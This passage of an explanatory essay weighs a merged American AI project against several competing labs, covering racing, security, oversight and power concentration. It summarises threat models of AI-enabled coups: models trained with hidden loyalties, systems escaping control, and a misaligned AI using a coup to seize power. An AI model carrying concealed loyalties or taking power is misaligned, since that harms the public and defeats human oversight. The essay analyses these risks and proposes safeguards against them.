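A single American project would reduce racing between Western labs, which might otherwise neglect safety to stay ahead. But regulation could also reduce some of that racing, and rival labs have reasons to expose each other's mistakes. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all the chips would speed up the American project, and a bigger lead would leave more time to slow down when development becomes dangerous. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own labs.

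It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure than several smaller labs. It would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it would have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit than the smaller labs combined.

The third effect is on the concentration of power, where Forethought sees the greatest danger. A single project would have no competitors able to judge its claims and little commercial reason to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the White House, since a president could spend more time on one project than on each of five. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, but insists that no one should be very confident either way.

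Supporters of a merger can reply that every extra project is another chance of disaster. If each of five labs independently had a 5% chance of building a system that escaped control, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

The labs' risks aren't independent, because the labs use similar methods. The merged project's risk also might not stay at 5%, since it would have more chips and might be under more pressure to beat China. The argument is still somewhat persuasive if a single failure anywhere would be catastrophic.

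A compromise would be to let one project train the largest models while many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. Customers would keep some choice, and only one organisation would be working at the frontier. Forethought replies that this arrangement would depend on policy. A company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly has to sell them only while its rules require it, and it may become powerful enough to change those rules.

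### A shared project and the risk of a coup

Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and civil servants. *AI-enabled coups*, a later Forethought study, argues that AI able to do these people's work could remove that need. Leaders could order the government's AI systems to obey them personally. Someone who helped train a model could give it a loyalty that stayed hidden when other people used it. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade.

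A project that officials and executives run together is exposed to all three. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five leading rival companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, according to a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. Outside researchers join, and they build a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. The overseers are a committee of company leaders and government officials, including the president. The *AI 2027* team told Lawfare that the committee ends up in control because it chooses the AI's goals. This is the better ending, since in the other the AI kills everyone.

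Sharing control helps officials and executives check each other as long as they disagree and either side can stop the project. But if the committee has ten members, a conspiracy needs at most ten people, and perhaps only a majority of six.

Aschenbrenner also worries about coups, but by private companies. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that by then AI would have replaced most of the employees who might have objected. He and Forethought reach opposite conclusions largely because they compare a joint project with different alternatives. Bringing in the government would add a check on a single company that was far ahead, but merging several closely matched labs would remove the checks they provide on one another. The leading labs were trading places every few weeks in early 2026, so for now Forethought's argument is stronger.

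*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* claims that models as good at hacking as Mythos reduce the number of people needed to disrupt important infrastructure at a critical moment. That seems right, even if no existing AI could replace an army or run a country. But a group that can switch off a capital's electricity still has to get millions of people to obey it the next day. The danger becomes much greater once AI systems do a large part of a government's ordinary work.

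Anyone who used AI to seize power would also have to trust it. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, they could not easily have people supervise the AI at the same time, so a misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups tend not to be cautious.

The most direct protection would be to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including their own developers and the president. Outside experts could check a model for hidden loyalties before an agency used it. Congress, the courts and several agencies could each have models about as good as the White House's. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

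Refusals of this kind conflict with current American policy, since the D.C. Circuit's ruling and Memorandum 11 both treat a supplier's power to block a use as a risk. Congress could resolve this conflict by writing the refusals into law, so that they would no longer be a private company's veto. But a president planning to break the law could order someone to retrain the model to remove them. The law would therefore have to forbid changing the refusals without the consent of people the president couldn't dismiss, and give those people a way to check for unauthorized changes.
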